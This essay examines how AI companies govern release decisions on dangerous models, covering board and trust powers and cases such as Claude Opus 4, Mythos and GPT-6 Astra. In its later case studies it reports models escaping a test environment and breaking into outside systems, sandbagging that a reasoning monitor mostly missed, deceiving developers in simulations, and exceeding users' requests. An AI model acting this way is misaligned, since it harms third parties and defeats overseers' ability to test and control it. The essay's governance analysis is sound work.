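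The exception concerns marginal risk, the danger a company adds to what other developers' models already pose. Anthropic might think that models like its own make a catastrophe much more likely, but want to go ahead because competitors already sell similar ones. If that argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is the only decision about a model that the policy lets either body veto.

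The policy does not ask the directors or the trustees to judge whether the argument played a major role. The executives could keep the decision to themselves by relying on the strength of their safeguards instead of the argument. A finding that the risk is low also does not need approval from anyone outside management. If that finding were wrong, which would be the most dangerous mistake, the directors would receive a reassuring report about a decision already made.

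OpenAI has a similar exception, which lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are demanding, and arguably stricter in substance than Anthropic's, but OpenAI does not require any director to agree that it has met them.

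### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer include proposing changes to the policy, interpreting it, approving decisions about models, reviewing major contracts, making sure the work has enough resources, and receiving reports of rule violations.

Some of these responsibilities belong together, such as ruling on models and securing the money to test them. Others conflict. An officer who has approved a launch is a poor choice to investigate a complaint about it, and one who interprets the policy can decide that an inconvenient requirement does not apply. The Shuttle Program's managers had a similar power before the Columbia accident.

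The officer's independence depends on who can hire and dismiss them, and the policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff". It sets no reporting line to the board, does not protect the officer's pay, and does not stop the officer from holding another senior job. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A scientist of that rank would understand the tests better than almost anyone and could stand up to a CEO. But the appointment put one of the leaders of Anthropic's research in charge of judging its results, which is the overlap that a separate chief risk officer is supposed to prevent.

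Interpreting the policy gives a company real power, as a small episode from 2024 shows. Anthropic's staff replaced the tasks its policy specified for testing whether a model could act on its own. On one reading, the company should have changed the policy first. Anthropic disclosed this itself, along with three other lapses, and concluded that all four posed minimal risk. It thought the replacement test was stronger, and it may have been right. But Anthropic itself made the change, judged its risk and then rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity.

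Anthropic has done more to prevent the officer from suppressing complaints. Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, and they can send the report to someone other than the officer. The options include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets a quarterly update on complaints, substantiated or not, and hears promptly about any substantiated breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect complainants from retaliation. An updated version of these rules, published in March 2026, gives staff an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach.

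These channels would have helped Wells Fargo's directors. They are less useful to a biologist who thinks the CEO and the officer have misjudged a test result, because a bad judgement does not necessarily break a rule. The biologist could write a critical comment on the draft report, and the comment would reach the board, but the biologist has no right of formal dissent like NASA's.

Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the complete Risk Report to every employee with ordinary security clearance. It now promises the complete version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. The company has grown, and some of the material could be dangerous if it leaked. Two hundred is still a large group, but Anthropic does not state who chooses them.

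### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects against shareholders' returns. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that it did not consider this sufficient because the legal form permits directors to put the public first but does not make them answer to the public. The Trust is meant to provide that accountability. Its trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and are independent of its managers and investors, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July.

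The Trust elects directors and does not rule on models, so its main power is indirect. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who worked on the arrangement, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a way to give experts in AI and ethics the power, over time, to elect a majority of the board. A trustee who thought a launch was reckless could try to persuade the directors. If that failed, the Trust could replace the directors it had elected. Replacement is a powerful threat, but it would be slow to carry out if the launch were three weeks away.

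In April 2026 the Trust gained some direct influence over the evidence when it became able to ask for an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. Neither reviewers nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted report, have 30 days to comment, and can publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential material.

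A full outside review is compulsory if the Trust requests one. Otherwise, it is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The executives decide whether a model has crossed that threshold. If they wrongly conclude that it has not, the review that might have exposed their mistake is not compulsory. The Trust could still request the review, but only if its members suspected a problem.

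The reviewers also start too late to stop a launch. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, after the CEO and the officer have approved it. The company calls the reviews an experiment and may later require them to finish before the directors and trustees consider the report. In Gujarat, auditors became more truthful when the factories neither chose nor paid them. Anthropic still chooses its reviewers, although it has limited its control by letting the Trust veto its choice.

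The policy does not give the Trust a similar veto over who carries out the yearly review of procedure.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. It approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm and decides whether a borderline model needs testing under the framework. When staff send it the test results, the group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. It also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. All its recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the CEO or someone the CEO designates.

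OpenAI's system looks more like a separation of powers than Anthropic's, because one group studies the danger and somebody else accepts the residual risk. But the CEO or the CEO's delegate appoints the group's members and its chair, and the chair decides when the group needs a final decision. Members serve one-year terms and the leadership can reappoint them, so a member who wants another term has some reason to avoid a reputation for blocking launches. OpenAI says it uses annual terms to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping experienced people, and rotation does help keep a group from becoming set in its views. Longer terms controlled by the board would better protect members from pressure to approve launches.

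OpenAI also says that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so the leadership can decide without waiting for its advice. This rule lets the CEO proceed before the group has considered the evidence, which goes further than setting a deadline for advisers, a sensible measure.

The framework is less clear about whether the CEO can overturn a finding that a model has crossed a threshold. In one passage, the group determines that a model has crossed one and then recommends safeguards, but in another, the leadership makes "all final decisions". If the CEO can overturn the finding, the group only advises, and an outsider might never learn that it had reached a different conclusion.

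OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with exceptions for very sensitive information, which would let them compare the advice with what happened next. They can also report suspected breaches under the company's policy on raising concerns, but OpenAI's framework, unlike Anthropic's, does not promise that the directors will hear of them.

### The board committee and the attorneys general

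OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, has more formal power than any board risk committee in the bank studies. Early on, it spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes. Its first recommendation, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, was to establish independent governance. The *Preparedness Framework* lets the committee see how decisions are made, review those decisions and demand information. The board can reverse a decision or order a different one.

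The committee gained a stronger position in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and attached conditions. Under a memorandum with California, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The Foundation can still appoint and remove every director of the business. Delaware's conditions require those directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security.

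Because the committee can halt even a model that meets the thresholds, it can stop a launch without proving the Safety Advisory Group wrong. It could do so if, for example, the group found a model to be under the threshold but two directors thought the tests were poor. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes no comparable power for Anthropic's board or Trust. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit mandate for Anthropic's executives to defer to the board on such a release. Anthropic's directors could presumably still order the CEO to stop, as directors of any company can.

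The committee can veto a launch, but the company doesn't need its approval in advance, so the committee has to notice a reason to intervene. It gets most of its information from the leadership it oversees, as Enron's directors did. Its veto would be more useful if the company had to give it the full test results before every major release.

The committee has become more independent, but not fully. Many directors sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the business. The Foundation also owns 26% of the business, so it gains when the business does. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker. Two committee members are less tied to the business. The chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the business's board.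 According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Christiano has evaluated frontier models for the US government, so at least one member has done the kind of testing the committee has to judge.

### Google DeepMind's councils and other developers

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff draw up a response plan when a model reaches an early-warning score for a dangerous ability, and governance bodies within the company review and approve the plan. It named three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

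A council has an advantage over a single executive if its members reach their views separately and some of them have no stake in the launch. An outsider cannot tell from the framework whether this is the case, because it does not list the members or specify how they vote and which council handles which decision. Having three bodies that might be responsible could also blur responsibility, a problem the UK's banking commission criticised.

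The other large developers mostly keep the decision with senior managers. In frameworks published in 2025:

- Meta gave the release decision to a leadership team, after product or research staff and other reviewers had assessed the remaining risk.
- Microsoft gave it to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme or their delegates, and placed the framework under the company's existing internal audit and board oversight.
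- Amazon's testers had to report a crossing to the senior vice president for the team that built the model, the chief security officer and company lawyers.
- xAI planned to name a "risk owner" responsible for reducing each danger.

Amazon's rule sends the result to a security chief and a lawyer as well as the executive whose product it threatens, which makes it harder for one person to ignore. Microsoft is unusual in relying on internal auditors to check the process, so it did not have to create a new body to do so. xAI's risk owners are in effect first-line managers, and naming an owner does not give anyone else the job of challenging them.

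### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance, which includes oversight. The companies' total scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

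Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. A developer could therefore improve a great deal by borrowing from its competitors, but it would still fall far short of the researchers' standard.

The totals combine all four areas, so a low total does not necessarily mean weak oversight. They also depend on the choice of criteria, and someone who thought aviation or nuclear power was a poor guide to AI would choose different ones. The larger limitation is that Stelling and colleagues graded documents. A company would earn credit for writing down a chief risk officer's duties even if nobody listened to the officer. It would score badly if its policy was short, even if its culture was candid. The bank studies had the same problem when they counted risk committees. Several frameworks, including Anthropic's, have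 also changed since the study.

### Is Anthropic's board a third line?

In September 2024 Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* that the board was the company's third line. He said that the board, with support from the Trust and outside partners, gave an independent view of important safety decisions and was ultimately responsible for approving the release of new frontier models. A critic replied online that the board was not independent because it consisted of two executives, an investor and one other person.

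The critic had a good point about the board's membership, but the label "third line" also doesn't fit the board because the third line may not take management decisions, such as approving a launch. The directors would still need somebody independent to check the work they rely on. Anthropic's policy provides for an internal review of how staff carry it out, but does not require the reviewers to be independent of the people they review.

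Bowman's account of who approves releases also doesn't match the current policy, which normally leaves that to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The board has changed a lot since 2024. Since February 2026, the Trust has had separate rights to elect four of its seven directors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The Trust kept those rights after Anthropic completed its stock market flotation on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. That vote elects the other three directors, so public shareholders do not control those seats.

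The critic's objection is weaker than it was, because people with no shares in Anthropic now choose most of the directors. But Dario Amodei, the CEO, is still on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it. If the three directors elected by the general vote favoured a launch, all four of the Trust's directors would have to oppose it to stop it.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms, so a trustee's place depends on the other trustees and not on Anthropic's managers, though the co-founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. One of the five posts was vacant when Anthropic issued its final prospectus. In October, Kahn (2026) reported the appointment of the newest trustee, the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist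 Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) is more sceptical of the Trust. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Former central bankers and physicists may be very good at choosing directors, but they would find it harder to judge whether a Risk Report's argument about marginal risk holds up, which they may one day have to do under the policy. The right to call in outside reviewers partly makes up for that, provided the trustees know when to use it.

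With the flotation, everyone at the company also sees every day what a delayed launch would cost. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, says she expects the real test to come when "the question of public benefit becomes costly". Because the founders control the general vote, disappointed shareholders cannot simply replace the directors. This protects a board that wants to delay a launch, but it equally protects the founders if they want to go ahead.

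### Written powers and actual ones

All of these arrangements are promises, and outsiders can check only a few. They can confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report, or read in its stock market filings who elects the directors. They generally cannot see whether the Responsible Scaling Officer has ever refused a launch that the CEO wanted. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing a model, but not whether the Safety Advisory Group advised against the release. Anthropic sends critical comments from staff to the board and the Trust, but does not promise to publish them.

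Public statements by the people involved don't settle the matter. When Zachary Robinson left the Trust, Anthropic published a farewell in which Robinson admired the leadership's commitment to safety. A trustee might have written something similar whether they had argued for years without success or had never needed to argue.

A company can also change the staff behind a written role without changing the document. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The *Preparedness Framework* does not settle this, because it assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership but does not specify which staff supply the evidence. A reorganisation could therefore weaken the testing without breaking any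 commitment.

OpenAI's staff made their first Critical determination under a framework that the company had already decided to replace. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, it still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a commitment, and it did strengthen its safeguards.

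The most public test of a board's power at an AI company came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The directors had the legal right to do this, but employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The dismissal did not involve a capability threshold, and an independent review later attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. Directors who tried to halt a valuable launch could meet the same resistance from staff who own shares, most of whom would not have seen the evidence behind the decision.

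## Threshold decisions AI companies have actually made

Before dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, some of OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out whether the company followed its own release process. By 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board meant to review important models before release. That year Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to The New York Times in 2024, Microsoft first denied it and then confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

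The journalist Keach Hagey gives two more examples in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. In late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the records and found approval for only one. In 2023, Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, could skip the safety board's review. The top lawyer told Murati he had not said so. Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection of the period.

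A signed record can establish whether a review took place. In the cases since 2025, the companies clearly ran tests, but it is harder to tell what the results meant and who decided.

### Claude Opus 4 and a narrower security standard

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had treated a fivefold improvement as the sign of a serious increase in risk, but it decided that this result was too close to that level to count as a pass.

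Anthropic added filters for dangerous questions to Claude Opus 4 and tightened the security around the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched the same day, kept the standard protections. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the authority to decide.

Eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model was about to require. The standard already made an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, an amended footnote extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The company called the revision minor, and few organisations could stop a skilled employee who was determined to steal a model. But Anthropic made the change shortly before it had to declare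 that it met the standard, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met the old one.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of being able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The model passed most of the automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that ability. According to the model's system card, the determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could make the model a replacement for such a researcher within three months.

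People who use a model all day know its weaknesses better than test designers do, so the survey was reasonable evidence. But it was small. If one employee in ten disagreed with the majority, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. The respondents also worked for Anthropic, which would have to bear the consequences of a "yes". This helps explain why the company called such assessments "more subjective than we would like".

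Anthropic still did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. Above the threshold, its policy required the company to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable successor. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February, five days after releasing the model.

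Taking the precaution regardless is a sensible way to handle a doubtful finding, because a mistake then does less harm. It also let Anthropic describe the risks without accepting that its policy required it to act on them.

### Did costly triggers discourage honest findings?

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. It argued mainly that a company that pauses alone falls behind less careful competitors and loses its influence. It also argued that the burdensome consequences of finding that a model had crossed a threshold discouraged the company from making that finding, and Karnofsky supported this with his account of pressure inside the company.

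Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had. It could have honoured its promise to pause and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used an exception already in the policy. The first version of the policy limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor on the way to causing a catastrophe, and the second extended it to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The third option, which Anthropic chose, was to drop the promise and explain why.

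Williams and Freund think that relying on the exception would have created a new temptation to argue that an additional dangerous model added little risk. Anthropic's new policy moved some of the pressure to the estimate of that risk. The same two executives no longer face a pause if they find that a model has crossed a threshold, but they still have to judge how much risk it adds, and a low estimate is still the convenient one.

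Critics also argue that the old promise was useful even if nobody expected Anthropic to keep it, because a launch without adequate safeguards would have been an obvious breach and would have attracted scrutiny. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk, published alongside a launch, would provoke the same reaction. They note that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let the promise seem firmer than it was. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. Among other changes, they suggest that the company could easily have required the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

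Anthropic's record fits the incentive argument but does not prove it. Under the old policy, the company declared a possible crossing when the safeguards were manageable and found no crossing when the consequences would have been more burdensome. One would expect this pattern if the burden influenced the findings, but also if Claude Opus 4 was close to its threshold and Claude Opus 4.6 was not.

### Mythos: a restriction without a threshold

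On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that only selected technology and cybersecurity companies would get Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic was the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

No capability threshold required this. Anthropic's old policy had listed cyber operations as an ability to watch but not as a formal category, and the February rewrite removed all references to them. Five days before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development or take other measures that the policy did not require. It then used that freedom to act on a danger the policy left out.

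The disadvantage of deciding without a threshold is that nobody outside the company can check the decision against a rule. A threshold would have set how much hacking ability was too much for a general release and what had to change before customers could have the model. Anthropic released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, said at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

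The Long-Term Benefit Trust had little formal power over the Mythos decision. The policy gave it a vote only if Anthropic based a decision to go ahead partly on how much the model added to the risk competitors already posed. The Trust gained the right to request outside reviews and a guarantee of regular briefings on 29 April, three weeks after Anthropic announced the restriction. If the trustees influenced the restriction, they must have done so by persuasion or through the directors they had elected. Anthropic announced the restriction as a company, so the public record does not show which part the trustees played and which the executives did.

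### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's handling of Astra is much better documented. It began in July 2026, when other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day, along with a pause in some of its internal work. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it planned to delay the release.

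OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported that a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. It said that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring the models took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

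OpenAI also gave staff well below the chief executive the power to stop work. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof is on those who want to continue, as the Columbia investigators thought it should have been for NASA's shuttle flights. The rule covers incidents during training and testing, but not the decision to release a model.

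Anthropic took a different position that same month. On 14 August it argued that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after staff mistakenly gave them an internet connection. The two companies may have had different evidence or different standards, but outsiders could not tell which.

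OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

### How strong the evidence on Astra was

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

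Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two unreported flaws during the test.

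Experts at the company then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack. They supervised the work but could not offer hints. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the protections ordinary users have, so they asked Astra to attack the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

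An outside firm, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI found that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, though an executive who wanted to avoid that label could have argued otherwise. One browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" systems, and the independent testers had found limits that OpenAI's own staff had not. The decision is the clearest public example of a company interpreting a loosely worded threshold against its own commercial interest.

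The timing makes the example somewhat less impressive. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, the company said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused only some of the work. By the time it made the formal finding in September, it had restarted the large training run and considered the safeguards ready. The delay therefore came from the precautionary determination in August, not the formal finding. The testing and safeguards may simply have taken that long, but an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI waited to make the finding until it would no longer halt development.

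### Who decided about Astra

OpenAI's announcements in August and September use "we" throughout. They say what the evidence "led us to conclude" and what "we now believe", but not which person or committee reached the conclusion.

The system card is more specific about one of the two decisions. It says an internal report on the safeguards informed "our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that they were sufficient for a public launch. So the group advised, and Altman or a delegate accepted the residual risk, as the company's framework prescribes.

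The finding that Astra had crossed the threshold has no such attribution. The card states only that "we determined" it. The Safety Advisory Group may have made the finding itself or made a recommendation that Altman approved. The framework leaves unclear whether the chief executive can overturn the group's finding, and Astra was a chance to settle that in practice.

Reporters did not learn who made the decision. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, and Fouad Matin, a researcher, explained it to them in a briefing on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Altman defended the slowdown in public, but that does not mean he made the decision. He told the newsletter Sources that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum", as quoted in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*.

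The system card's account of the launch decision does not mention the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release. The directors may have examined the evidence closely and agreed, or they may have heard about the launch afterwards. The account also does not record whether anyone in the Safety Advisory Group objected.

By 19 August, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and several other senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had left the company. OpenAI did not disclose whether any of them had belonged to the Safety Advisory Group or taken part in the August finding. Altman confirmed to Axios that the government had also reviewed Astra, under a voluntary process, before its release (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

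### The findings that got less attention

Most news coverage of Astra was about the threshold it crossed. Astra's system card also includes findings that the model had not crossed other thresholds, and an undeclared crossing would be hidden among such findings.

In biology, OpenAI treated Astra as High to be cautious, because the model exceeded the trigger scores on three of four tests. OpenAI found that Astra had not reached Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a new threat. Staff had just retired two of the three tests they used to judge whether a model was Critical, and added three new ones. Astra scored below the trigger on all four tests in the new set. In one, it had to predict which coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals, and it scored no higher than 0.45, when the trigger was 0.75.

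OpenAI set the triggers for the new tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote that choosing them was difficult. It had good reasons to replace the old tests. In one of them, earlier versions of the model had used a label that testers accidentally left visible to work out how many correct answers to look for. OpenAI also reported results from the old tests one last time, and Astra scored below those triggers too. Even so, OpenAI's own staff changed the tests and set the new triggers shortly before using them to clear a model.

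Astra also stayed below the High threshold for AI research. It fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. This score was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's but below the company's trigger for that test.

All of these findings assume that the model was trying to do well. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI had no evidence that Astra had done this without being told to, but a low score from Astra is still weaker evidence of safety than the same score from its predecessor.

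Outsiders can make these criticisms only because OpenAI itself published all of this, including the unflattering parts. A company that released only its conclusions would look more certain and be harder to fault.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, by then the head of safety systems, explained that it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them.

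OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The model's faults were probably so serious because an AI agent that works alone for hours can do more damage by exceeding its instructions than a chatbot whose user reads every answer.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave, not because it had crossed one of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework. The framework has no threshold for deception, so outsiders could not compare the result with a published standard. They could at least argue about whether Astra's attack on a browser met the written definition of Critical.

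OpenAI named Jain as the person explaining the decision, but did not say who set the standard, who judged that the model didn't meet it, or whether anyone wanted to release it anyway. If Jain's team had the power to refuse the launch, OpenAI has something like NASA's technical authority in practice, regardless of what is in its framework. If Altman made the choice on the team's advice, the next decision could be the opposite on similar evidence.

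The cancellation came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it. Jackson also expects some people to dismiss the cancellation as a publicity stunt. Talk of danger has helped AI companies seem important in the past, but Jackson points to signs that investors were by then reacting badly to safety worries, which makes a stunt less plausible.

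OpenAI said it would build later models on the same base while it worked on the faults. It therefore lost a launch, but not everything it had spent on training.

On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the Astra model already on sale had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, for instance by inventing identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI had said at launch that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 9 September it had added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The institute's result shows that outside testers could reach a less favourable view within a month, but it does not prove that the release was a mistake, because the model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation.

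### Crossings that nobody declared

The table compares the five decisions.

| Model | Finding | Response | Who is named as deciding | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | May have crossed, in biology | Launch with stricter safeguards | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy | "Reasonable", by Anthropic's account |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Not crossed, in AI research | Launch, then a sabotage report | The same two, under the policy | Writing the report |
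| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No threshold applied | Access for selected companies | Anthropic as a company | About two months without general sales |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | May have crossed, then crossed, in cyberattacks | Paused work, then launch with stronger safeguards | "We" for the finding; leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, for the safeguards | Weeks of delay and heavy spending on monitoring |
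| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No threshold applied | Cancelled launch | OpenAI as a company | A major launch |

These cases show that a company can find its own product too dangerous even when the finding costs it money, contrary to the most cynical prediction. OpenAI paused valuable training and cancelled a model while preparing to go public. Toner, who as an OpenAI director had found the gaps in its safety approvals, called the August pause a positive sign.

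The companies may also have benefited from caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A break-in by a newly released model would have been a disaster for a company about to go public. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much these decisions cost in lost sales, so outsiders cannot compare that cost with the benefits. The longest known delays lasted weeks or a few months, so it is unclear from these cases what a company would do if adequate safeguards took two years.

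The larger gap is that outsiders can't count the crossings that companies miss or conceal. Suppose that developers test 50 models over several years and announce that five have crossed a threshold. They may have judged every model correctly, or they may have missed or concealed ten of 15 crossings. In either case, the public would see five announcements and 45 system cards in which the developer states that the model was below the threshold.

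Companies may also have been more cautious than the public record shows. OpenAI confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra only after a newspaper had reported it, and a model that a company quietly abandons before announcing it leaves no public trace. The five known cases are a poor sample because they are the decisions that companies wanted to publicise, had promised to publish or could not keep secret, so they could make companies look either more or less cautious than they are.

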